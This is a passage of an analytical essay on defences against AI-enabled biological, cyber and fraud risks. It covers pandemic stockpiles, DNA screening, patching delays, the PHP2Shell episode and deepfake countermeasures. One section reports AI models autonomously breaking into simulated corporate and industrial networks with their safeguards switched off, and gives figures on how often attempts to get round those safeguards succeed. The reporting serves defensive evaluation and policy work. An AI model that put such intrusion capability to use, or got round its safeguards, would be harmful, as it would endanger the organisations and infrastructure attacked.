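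Contact tracing and quarantine then reduce the number of people each patient infects. If that number starts at *R*, an outbreak shrinks once these measures prevent more than 1 − 1/*R* of infections, which is a third for *R* = 1.5 and two thirds for *R* = 3. Tracing alone rarely prevents two thirds of infections when people are infectious before they feel ill.

Contact tracing can prevent many infections. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant and colleagues, 2021) studied the contact tracing app for England and Wales in its first three months, when about 28% of the population used it regularly. The study estimated that the app averted about 284,000 cases by one method and about 594,000 by the other. Both estimates depend on assumptions about what would have happened without the app, and on people obeying a message to stay at home. A government can prepare for quarantines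 by arranging sick pay and deliveries in advance.

### Stockpiles

The report's table lists stockpiles of medicines and equipment under recovery, but many are useful only if they arrive during the attack. The United States plans its response according to how fast the agent works. Its Strategic National Stockpile, which received about $980 million for 2024, keeps packages of general medical supplies that can reach any part of the country within 12 hours of a decision to send them. For anthrax, cities plan to give antibiotics within 48 hours to everyone exposed.

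A victim of nerve gas cannot wait that long. The CHEMPACK programme therefore keeps nearly 2,000 containers of antidotes at about 1,300 places, many of them hospitals, so that more than 90% of Americans live within an hour of one. This is probably the best example of a working defence against chemical attack, although the 90% figure reflects where the containers are, not how quickly patients would receive a dose.

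Stocks also run down. The national stockpile gave out tens of millions of protective masks during the 2009 influenza pandemic and never fully replaced them. In March 2020 the health department said it had about 1% of the 3.5 billion masks the country might need in a severe pandemic. Masks are still worth storing against an unknown threat because they work against many airborne infections, whereas a vaccine or an antidote helps only if the planners guessed the agent correctly.

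### International rules

A country with strict screening is still exposed to an outbreak that starts elsewhere. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* divides countries into those with formal screening rules, those that rely on guidance and those with neither. It identifies ISO 20688-2, published in 2024, as the first globally negotiated technical standard for screening DNA orders, but no country has to adopt it.

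Trade may do more than treaties to spread DNA screening abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers buy 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA. Foreign companies would have to follow American rules to sell to them, so a law covering the whole American market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. Suppliers that don't need American customers could still ignore it. China and India have no national screening policy, though large Chinese providers such as BGI have joined the industry consortium and say they screen.

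An international organisation inspects chemical plants under the treaty that bans chemical weapons, but the equivalent treaty for biological weapons has no inspectors. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) has a chapter on tracing an attack to its source, which it treats as a form of deterrence. The risk of being traced might deter a state that fears retaliation, but probably not someone who expects to die.

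### Whether attackers have the advantage

In the 2026 edition of the report, Bengio and colleagues cautiously write that one study "suggests" that offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase this advantage. Their only source for this is a RAND Corporation paper, *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* by Aveggio, Patel and colleagues (2025). The paper is a conceptual analysis of asymmetries between offence and defence; biological attacks are too rare for anyone to calculate the balance from past cases.

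An attacker can choose one biological or chemical agent and one moment to use it, while defenders have to prepare for many agents all the time. Defenders also can't update millions of people's immune systems overnight, the way software companies can send a correction to millions of computers.

Most would-be attackers, however, have limited capabilities, as the experience of Aum Shinrikyo and the trial by Hong and colleagues both suggest. Defenders can work openly, with large budgets and legal access to laboratories. Whether offence has the advantage therefore depends heavily on the attacker. A novice who must buy DNA from a company that screens orders is at a disadvantage, but a state with its own laboratories and trained staff may not be. AI matters most if it brings novices closer to the capabilities of such a state.

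Bengio and colleagues also reply that AI can speed up the development of medicines and vaccines and help to detect outbreaks. Moderna's coronavirus vaccine shows that design can be fast while the later steps remain slow. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and Moderna settled its design two days later, so an AI model that designed the same vaccine instantly would have saved two days. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, 65 days after the genome was published, and American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, after 342 days.

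AI could save more time by finding drugs for diseases where design is the hard part, or by helping to plan trials and run factories. But defenders, unlike attackers, must show that a medicine is safe and then make millions of doses, so faster design will help them much less unless governments have trial networks and spare factory capacity ready beforehand. Similarly, Gronvall supports DNA screening but calls it only one tool among many. She also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

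## Hardening computer systems and critical infrastructure

Software companies can release a fix far faster than drug companies can deliver a vaccine, but many customers take weeks to install it, and some never do. This delay matters more now that AI helps both attackers and defenders find flaws faster.

The report's table lists five practical measures against AI-enabled cyberattacks. The studies of their effects mostly concern human criminals and simple automated tools.

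### How the five measures limit an attack

The second proof of identity in multi-factor authentication can be a code on a phone or a small device called a security key. Google reported in 2019 that a code sent by text message blocked 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of targeted ones, while security keys blocked them all. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, a Microsoft study by Meyer and colleagues (2023), estimated that multi-factor authentication cut the risk of an account takeover by 99%, and by almost as much when the password had already leaked.

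Multi-factor authentication benefits a whole organisation less, because attackers have other ways in. In *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan (2023) compared its clients' answers about their security with their insurance claims. Clients that used multi-factor authentication for all their sensitive data and remote logins were only about 30% less likely to suffer a successful attack.

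In a regular vulnerability assessment, staff or an outside firm scan an organisation's computers for known flaws and insecure settings, rank them by danger and later check that someone has fixed them. This lets the organisation fix weaknesses before an attacker exploits them. Marsh McLennan's clients that fixed serious flaws within seven days had about half the risk of an incident, but only 24% did so. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, offers free scanning and says that organisations typically cut their exposure by 40% in the first year. Neither the lower risk nor the 40% cut was measured in a randomised trial, and organisations that fix flaws quickly are probably careful in other ways too.

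Network segmentation divides a network so that each machine can reach only the others it needs. An intruder who takes over one computer has to break through another barrier to get further. Independent measurements of its effect are scarce. In a 2022 simulation by the security firm Bishop Fox, segmentation combined with detection software stopped ransomware about four times as fast as detection software alone, but Illumio, which sells segmentation products, commissioned the test. In a power station or a waterworks, the most important boundary separates the office computers from the machines that open valves or switch current.

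Automatic shutdown cuts off an infected machine or account without waiting for a person to decide, while backup systems keep essential work going. Microsoft (2024) reported in its *Digital Defense Report* that the share of ransomware attacks that got as far as encrypting files had fallen threefold in two years, and attributed this partly to its own automatic disruption software. However, a false alarm can shut down a healthy system.

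Even a justified shutdown can be very disruptive if no backup can take over. Colonial Pipeline carries almost half the fuel used on the American East Coast. In late April 2021, criminals entered its office network through an old remote-access account protected only by a password. On 7 May they launched a ransomware attack, and the company shut down the pipeline in case the attack spread to the controls. The pipeline stayed shut for five days, and thousands of petrol stations ran dry.

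Offline backups are copies of data and software kept on storage disconnected from the network, so an intruder can't delete them. In 2017 malware wiped nearly every copy of the directory that controlled access to the network of the Danish shipping company Maersk. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected it. Staff used it to help rebuild 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days.

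Sophos, a security company, surveyed nearly 3,000 organisations that had suffered ransomware attacks. The median cost of recovery was $3 million when the attackers had also reached the backups and $375,000 when they had not. Some of this gap probably arises because organisations that protect their backups are better managed in general, but it is large enough to suggest that keeping backups out of attackers' reach is worth the effort.

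### The offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance is the relative advantage of attackers and defenders in a particular field. In computer security, both sides often need the same tool. Someone whose program finds a flaw can fix the flaw or exploit it, and the search works the same way in either case. Bengio and colleagues therefore warn that research meant to help defenders may also strengthen attackers.

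This doesn't mean that better tools always leave the balance where it was. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that growing investment on both sides can favour attackers at first and defenders later, and they use the discovery of software flaws as an example. A simple model shows why. Suppose a program has *N* flaws. Defenders find and fix a share *p* of them, and attackers independently find a share *q*. The attackers can then use

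*N* × *q* × (1 − *p*)

flaws. If both sides have equally good tools, *p* equals *q*, and the result rises until each side finds half of the flaws, then falls towards zero.

That assumes every user installs every fix. If only a share *s* of machines do so, the average machine has *N* × *q* × (1 − *s* × *p*) usable flaws. For a program with 100 flaws, the figures are:

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if everyone installs the fixes | Usable flaws if half of machines install them |
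|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 18 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |

Very good tools favour the defenders if everyone installs the fixes, but if only half of machines get them, each improvement in the tools makes the average machine less safe.

The model is crude in two ways. Two sides with the same tool would tend to find the same flaws, which helps a defender who searches first. But an attacker may need only one usable flaw, so even nine could be too many. The model's main lesson is probably still right: the balance depends on how quickly and widely people install fixes, as well as on who has the better AI.

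### Finding, fixing and installing

Defenders usually keep a flaw secret while they write and test the fix, known as a patch. During this time, only attackers who have found the flaw themselves or heard about it can exploit it. Once defenders release the patch, anyone can compare the old program with the new one and see where the flaw was. Users are then in more danger than before until they install the patch.

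Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024) examined flaws that the US government lists as already exploited by criminals. Organisations took about 55 days to fix half of them after a patch became available, while mass exploitation typically appeared within five days.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the number of unpatched machines halves every *h* days. The share still exposed *t* days after release is then 2^(−*t*/*h*). With Verizon's figure of 55 days, 94% of machines are still exposed when the attacks begin on day five. Halving every five days would reduce that share to 50%, and halving every day would reduce it to 3%. AI that writes patches faster shortens the secret stage but doesn't change these percentages.

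AI can also make delays in patching more harmful by helping attackers learn from a patch more quickly. If attacks began one day after a patch's release instead of five, even defenders who halve their number of unpatched machines each day would still have half of them left to patch.

Patches are slow to install for practical reasons. An organisation has to know which programs it runs, test that the patch won't break them and often stop a service to install it. Some industrial equipment runs for decades and can be stopped only during planned maintenance. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explained the attackers' advantage with the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers have technical problems, while defenders have political ones. AI is better at solving technical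 problems, so it can write a patch but can't easily persuade a hospital manager to shut down the appointments system during working hours.

Meanwhile, there are more patches to install. In November 2026 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month. He also credited AI with finding and fixing flaws faster than ever (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The faster fixes help anyone whose computers update automatically, but people who test each patch by hand face a growing backlog.

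### AI in the hands of defenders

DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition to build AI systems that find and fix software flaws without human help. For the final, in August 2025, the organisers planted flaws in widely used open-source programs. The seven finalists' systems together found 54 of them, more than three quarters, compared with 37% in the semi-final a year earlier. They fixed 43 of the planted flaws and also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted.

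DARPA reported an average cost of about $152 per task and an average time of 45 minutes to produce a patch. Each useful patch cost more than $152 because not every task led to a confirmed flaw, but still far less than a specialist's fee. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than those that have survived years of human review.

The report's best example from outside a competition is Big Sleep, an AI agent that Google built to search for unknown flaws. In July 2025 Google announced that its analysts had seen signs of attackers preparing to use a flaw in SQLite, a database program found in most phones and browsers. Big Sleep located the flaw, and the developers fixed it before the attackers could use it. Bengio and colleagues write that the agent "reportedly" foiled the attack, which is reasonable caution because the account comes from Google alone. Google's announcement did not include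 the cost or the number of searches that found nothing.

TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust), another DARPA project, funds tools that would automatically convert old programs from C to Rust. Much of the world's basic software is written in C, which leaves the programmer to manage the computer's memory. Small mistakes can let an attacker corrupt that memory. Rust is a newer language whose compiler rejects most such mistakes before the program runs. Converting old programs could therefore let defenders remove a whole class of flaws instead of finding them one by one.

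TRACTOR is still a research programme, and the best evidence for using safer languages comes from Google's Android phone system. Its developers began writing most new code in these languages, and memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. But they left most of the old code alone. Translating old code is harder than writing new code, because the translated program has to keep every behaviour that other software relies on. Translation also does not solve the installation problem, since someone must still replace the old program with the translated one.

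In 2026 AI companies also began giving defenders early access to strong models, which the report mentions that governments could encourage. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, announced in April, let selected companies and open-source groups use Claude Mythos Preview before any general release, with up to $100 million in usage credits. OpenAI offers a version of GPT-6.2 that refuses fewer security requests. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), only approved users in OpenAI's Daybreak programme can use this version, and OpenAI still monitors them.

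In the model above, early access raises *p* before *q* catches up. The benefit lasts only until attackers have an AI model of similar strength. How long that takes depends partly on how soon open-weight models match these abilities. Companies also have to choose who gets access, and a small water utility is less likely to apply than a bank.

### The PHP emergency

Events in October 2026 tested much of this. An estimated 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP. On 21 October, its developers released emergency patches for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run code on a website's server. Both were memory errors in PHP's core, which is written in C, so they are the kind of flaw TRACTOR is meant to remove.

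The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes a delay in fixing a security flaw. A developer saw the first signs of the flaw in 2024, while fixing a problem found by an outside audit. At the time, nobody knew a practical way to attack it. Every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking other software, and the security team, which decided by consensus, could not agree on one. Work stalled and restarted for months, a delay the Foundation calls "a structural failure".

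AI changed the team's priorities. OpenAI had included PHP in the Patch the Planet programme, under which the security firm Calif began auditing the language on 30 July 2026. On 11 August Calif reported that the flaw was exploitable after all, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. The Foundation then made the flaw the top priority, but the patches took another 71 days.

The episode also shows that a single search can miss the full extent of a problem. The Foundation had scanned PHP with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, yet it credits Calif, OpenAI and the security firm Wiz with revealing the full danger. AI-assisted research has also added to the team's work. Since 1 July, the team had dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. It uses AI to help sort them, but a person makes every decision.

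The secrecy broke down just before the planned release. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that Calif published a revealing video by mistake, and that the Foundation accuses another firm, Chainguard, of releasing the fix early. The Foundation brought the release forward by a day, but attackers had already started. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the patches came out, and mass activity to soon after the patches.

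Many servers could not use the patches because the developers fixed only PHP 8.2 and later. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes that older branches get no official release. An analysis that Greig cites found at least 758,000 internet addresses running versions that the developers no longer support. Researchers at Talos, Cisco's security arm, estimated that roughly half of the vulnerable systems might never get a patch. These systems illustrate the last column of the table above, where better tools make the average machine less safe.

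Even so, the feared wave of break-ins had not arrived by late October. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* on 22 October that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, while officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan knew of none that had worked. Within a few days, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* described no broad campaign.

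To avoid it, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, as did Japanese banks. In the report's terms, they gave up some normal service to limit the shock. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the response was an overreaction. This is hard to judge, because the outcome would look the same whether quick patching and shutdowns prevented harm or the flaws were never very dangerous. The German finding that the flaws were harder to exploit than expected suggests that luck played some part. Defenders found the flaws first, with AI's help, but this does not prove that their installation and disclosure procedures were good enough.

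### The hardest simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute tests attack capabilities on "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks that a model must break into without human help.

| Range | Type of network | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small company, weakly defended, with a planted route in | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
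| The Last Ones | | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Company with stronger defences and no planted route | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The first four results come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The rest come from the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026. A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault.

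The institute spent five months building Zero Energy and expected the test to last much longer. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the model's median time as 15.4 hours, with five hours as its fastest run, and its median cost as $168. That is close to the $152 per task in DARPA's competition. The two tasks are very different, but attackers and defenders can probably both afford the AI itself.

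The test range had automatic security controls but no security team watching and responding, so the result doesn't show whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access when defenders were looking for them. The network was also smaller than most companies' networks and had no real users. Thesis9 points out that these differences give an attacker fewer ways in but also less network to get through.

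A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, though no login details. The test is therefore better evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one from outside. It casts doubt on relying on internal barriers alone, but is less relevant to multi-factor authentication for logins from outside and irrelevant to offline backups.

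Finally, the institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, while the public gets a more restricted product. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but monitoring and other layers still have to catch about one request in twelve. The result with safeguards off is also more relevant to resilience, which has to work when safeguards have failed.

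Even without safeguards, the models have limits. The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 39% of "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and on none of the "Elite" ones. The AI Security Institute considers its own result a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

The NCSC responded the same day. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, it advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install patches within hours. That is far faster than Verizon's figure of 55 days, and most organisations could do it only by installing updates automatically and accepting that one will occasionally break something.

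### Is the balance still uncertain?

Bengio and colleagues conclude in the 2026 edition that the balance between offensive and defensive AI "remains uncertain". Tests on simulated networks now leave little doubt that the strongest models can carry out serious attacks. Evidence from real attacks has been slower to appear. As late as September, Martin wrote that software makers were issuing patches at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks, although models from several developers had by then reached real systems during security tests.

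Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that by late November the NCSC had seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September. AI was making attackers faster and more persistent, and their attacks cheaper. But none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities.

This is encouraging for the five measures, because old weaknesses usually have known remedies. Requiring a second proof of identity, for example, stops a stolen password from working whether a person or an AI agent enters it. But organisations can no longer safely leave a known weakness open for as long as they once could.

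"Uncertain" is therefore still a fair description of the overall balance between attackers and defenders, but it is probably too cautious for organisations with the weakest and strongest defences. Attackers have the advantage against organisations that patch slowly or run unsupported software, and AI is increasing that advantage. A well-staffed company with automatic updates, network monitoring staff and tested backups may be gaining from AI, since it can find and fix its own flaws before attackers exploit them. No published test has yet tried the strongest models against a network that well defended.

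Critical infrastructure is often more weakly defended because its equipment is old and hard to take out of service. NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns that Britain could face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and says "tech on the cheap" has left longstanding weaknesses in place. The result on Cooling Tower suggests that being unusual no longer keeps industrial controls safe.

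### How prepared countries believe they are

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook* (2025) reports a survey of 409 people in 57 countries. In Europe and North America, 15% of respondents lacked confidence in their country's ability to respond to a major cyberattack on critical infrastructure, compared with 36% in Africa and 42% in Latin America.

These answers can't show whether a country would cope. An average of seven respondents per country is far too few to compare nations, and executives and security specialists may know little about the local waterworks. Someone who has just seen an exercise fail may also be less confident than someone in a less prepared country that has never held one. The answers also predate the attack capabilities of 2026.

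Governments could measure preparedness more directly by recording how many hours a hospital needs to restore its systems from backup, or what share of machines have a critical patch a week after its release. Censys already makes the second kind of measurement for PHP by scanning the internet and publishing how many services in each country still run an affected version.

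## Defences against AI-generated fraud, fakes and manipulation

Software patches cannot stop an employee from paying a convincing impostor. In January 2024, a finance worker in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction and suspected a scam. The worker then joined a video call on which every other participant was a deepfake of the chief financial officer or another colleague. Deepfakes are AI-generated video or audio of people saying or doing things they never did. Convinced by the call, the worker sent about $25 million in 15 transfers.

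The report's table puts fakes, crime and manipulation in a single row. Most of the measures in that row help people recognise synthetic content, which is getting harder to do. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. Some of the better defences against fraud work even if nobody notices the fake.

### Media literacy

Media literacy teaching gives people signs of a fake image to look for, such as distorted hands or impossible shadows. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, tested five short lessons on 1,112 American adults. Each person received one lesson or none, then judged whether each of 15 images was real or fake. Ten were fake. Two weeks later, 764 of the participants judged a new set.

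| Lesson | Fakes recognised, same day | Fakes recognised, two weeks later | Real images recognised, same day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 63.5% | 84.0% |
| Written tips | 68.8% | 68.1% | 83.0% |
| Tips with example images | 74.3% | 68.4% | 80.0% |

The other three lessons were a game, practice with feedback and an explanation of how image generators work. None helped significantly, even on the same day. After two weeks, no group did significantly better than people who had received no lesson. A benefit of about five points may have remained, but the study was too small to confirm it.

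Geissler and colleagues conclude that the lessons did not make people more sceptical of real images, but their test of this was inconclusive. For the illustrated tips, the data are compatible with anything from a gain of about one point to a loss of nine points.

Even a small loss would matter, because most images people see are real. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 images in someone's feed are fake. At the rates in the table, the illustrated tips would help that person catch about one more fake, but would also lead them to wrongly doubt roughly 39 more real images. The calculation is rough, since people probably doubt fewer images at home than in an experiment about fakes.

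Such tips also go out of date. Most of the example images came from DALL-E 3, an image generator released in 2023, and newer generators draw hands much better.

Bengio and colleagues write that the right measures depend on a community's location, language and economic circumstances. *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news in the United States and India* (Guess and colleagues, 2020) tested Facebook's tips for spotting false news. The tips improved people's ability to tell mainstream from false headlines by 26.5% in the United States and by 17.5% among highly educated Indians recruited online, but had no measurable effect in a representative sample from a largely rural part of northern India. A government that tested a lesson only on educated internet users could therefore badly overestimate its value to everyone else.

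### Advance warning about manipulation

Other lessons teach people how manipulation works. Psychologists call this "inoculation" because people see a weakened example of a trick before they meet the real thing. A short video might explain how a speaker uses frightening language or presents two options as the only ones. This knowledge should stay useful for longer than advice about checking images for odd fingers, since the tricks are the same whether a person or an AI model uses them.

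*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek et al., 2022) reports six randomised experiments, with 6,464 people, on videos about manipulation techniques. The researchers then showed the videos as advertisements on YouTube and, within a day, asked some viewers to name the technique in a sample headline. Among 22,632 people, those who had seen a video did about 5% better than those who had not. The effect is small, but an advertisement can reach millions of people cheaply.

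*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens et al., 2025) reports five experiments, with 11,759 participants, on how long lessons in resisting misinformation remain effective. Written and video lessons could still work after a month, while the effect of games faded faster. Reminders helped people retain what they had learned.

However, some of the apparent benefit of inoculation may come from general suspicion. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed earlier experiments with inoculation games and found that players became more likely to call any headline false, but no better at telling true headlines from false ones. Inoculation studies also mostly measure answers to survey questions, so they provide much less evidence about whether people later resist a scam or a persuasive chatbot.

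### What labels change

Disclosure puts the burden on whoever makes or publishes the content. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required organisations that publish deepfakes to disclose them, with lighter duties for art and satire. Labels are much better at telling people where content came from than at protecting them from its influence.

Bengio and colleagues report that warnings raised the share of people who identified a deepfake video from 10.7% to 21.6%. The warning stated only that at least one of five videos was fake, so the experiment tested people's vigilance more than the effect of labels. A label on the fake itself identifies it, but people may still absorb the message. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many still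 relied on the confession when judging the person, even if they believed the warning that it was fake.

Labels do no better against written persuasion. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policies. The arguments moved opinions by almost ten percentage points on average. Nearly everyone believed the labels, but the labels did not significantly change how persuasive the arguments were. This is not necessarily a failure, because an argument's soundness doesn't depend on whether an AI wrote it.

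Labels can also lower trust in true content. Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or AI had written them. The wider effects may be limited. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested a labelled news article about a proposed policy on 3,861 people. The label made readers think the article was less accurate and lowered their interest in the policy, but it did not change their support for the policy or increase their general worry about misinformation.

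### Disclosure in the 2026 midterms

By 11 October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group, had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI for the American midterm elections in November. More than 70% of them did not disclose the use of AI, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). By the group's count, spending on such ads had risen from under $50,000 in 2024 to $137 million. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports a final figure of $187 million.

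The true rate of disclosure may have been even lower. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), an earlier count of 164 ads, explains that the researchers found ads by searching for AI disclaimers, checking news reports and using their own staff's judgement. Ads with a disclaimer were therefore easier to find than ads that used AI discreetly. In that count, the 69% of ads without a disclaimer accounted for 78% of the spending, so better-funded ads were less likely to carry one.

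Many of the undisclosed ads may have been harmless, because the count includes AI footage of ordinary events such as a handshake. Others were clearly deceptive in form. Ken Paxton's Texas Senate campaign showed an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue on God and gender.

No federal law requires a disclaimer on AI-generated political ads, and Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame the missing disclosures on a patchwork of state laws. New York requires disclosure, but Goldin (2026), in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, describes an ad there from Bruce Blakeman, Governor Kathy Hochul's Republican opponent, that used AI-generated images of Hochul and Mayor Zohran Mamdani without mentioning AI. The state Democratic Party complained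 to the Board of Elections in August, but a complaint does not help voters who have already seen the ad.

Campaigns also have a reason not to disclose their use of AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 people in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust. A campaign that discloses its use of AI would thus be at a disadvantage against an opponent that hides it, unless a regulator makes hiding it more damaging than disclosing it.

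### Detection on platforms

If the creator does not disclose that content is AI-generated, a platform can try to label it. The platform can look for a watermark or a record of origin attached to the file, or run a detection program. But skilled users can remove watermarks, and Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which detectors performed about 50% worse on real-world deepfakes than on the usual tests.

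Platforms also fail to use information they already have about where content came from. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a standard record of its origin to eight social media services. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would see it. China's legal requirements go further than most countries'. Since September 2025, platforms there have had to check files for such records and mark suspected AI content.

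The report lists labelling under absorption because it lets a platform keep running while fakes circulate. Labelling would not have helped Arup, since the fake colleagues appeared on a private call.

### Corrections

Once a fake has spread, a newspaper can publish a correction, a company can warn customers that someone has cloned its director's voice, and a platform can attach a note to the post. Corrections work fairly well on people who see them. Porter and Wood (2021), in *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain. The fact-checks reduced false beliefs by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. The false claims were ordinary ones, but nothing suggests that AI-generated claims are harder to correct.

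Timing is a bigger problem. Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, studied notes that volunteers write on misleading posts on X. Reposts fell by about 46% once a note appeared, but by much less over the whole life of the post, because most sharing had already happened. Suppose that the rate of sharing halves every six hours and a note appears 15 hours after the post. About 18% of the sharing remains, so cutting it by 46% prevents about 8% of the total.

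A fake released just before an election leaves little time to correct it. Two days before Slovakia's vote in September 2023, a fake recording circulated in which a party leader seemed to discuss rigging the election. Slovak law restricts campaigning and election coverage in the 48 hours before a vote, which made the recording harder to rebut. Nobody has shown that it changed the result.

### Legal liability

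The last defence in the row is holding people accountable for harmful synthetic content. A court or regulator has to identify who made or spread it, show that doing so broke a law, and collect the penalty. This can be hard even when the person responsible admits their role, as a New Hampshire case shows. In January 2024, thousands of voters received calls that used a clone of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting in the state's primary. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted commissioning the calls. The federal communications regulator fined him $6 million, and the phone company that carried the calls paid $1 million. But in June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of every criminal charge.

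Bengio and colleagues note that investigators struggle to trace AI-generated content to its creator, especially when the creator used an open-weight model. Free speech protections limit what a law can forbid. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, one because it restricted too much lawful speech and the other because federal law protects platforms from liability for their users' posts. Liability is probably most useful against identifiable organisations, such as campaigns, phone companies and platforms.

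### Checks on payments

Companies often train their staff to recognise fraudulent messages, but the benefit can be very small. Ho and colleagues sent simulated scam emails to more than 19,500 employees of an American hospital system over eight months (*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, 2025). Trained employees fell for them only 1.7% less often than untrained ones.

In a call-back check, an employee who is asked to make a large payment or change a supplier's bank details ends the conversation and rings the person on a number from the company's own records. The quality of the fake then hardly matters, because the call goes to the real person. Asking a question that an impostor is unlikely to be able to answer can also help. In July 2024 a Ferrari executive, suspicious of a caller who sounded like the chief executive, asked which book the real one had recently recommended,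 and the caller hung up. Families can agree on a secret word to use in the same way.

These checks fail when people skip them, which criminals encourage by demanding speed or secrecy. A company can reduce this risk by having its payment system require a second person's approval, even for the chief executive. There is little independent data on how much call-backs reduce fraud.

Banks can also stop money from reaching criminals. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The delay gives the customer time to reconsider, but some victims trust the criminal more than the bank and insist on paying. In such cases, police in Singapore can order banks to restrict the person's transactions for 30 days at a time, under a law in force since July 2025.

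How much stolen money can be recovered after a transfer depends on how quickly the victim reports it. The FBI has a team that asks banks to freeze stolen money before criminals move it on. In 2024 it acted on about 3,000 complaints involving $848 million and froze $562 million, or 66%. That rate covers only cases reported early enough for the team to try. Americans reported losing $2.8 billion that year to business email compromise alone, in which criminals impersonate a colleague or supplier.

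Britain also makes banks repay many victims. Since 7 October 2024, a customer tricked by a criminal into sending a domestic bank transfer can usually claim up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost. According to the Payment Systems Regulator, in the first three months victims got back 86% of the money lost in eligible cases. The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and small charities, so it would not help a company like Arup.

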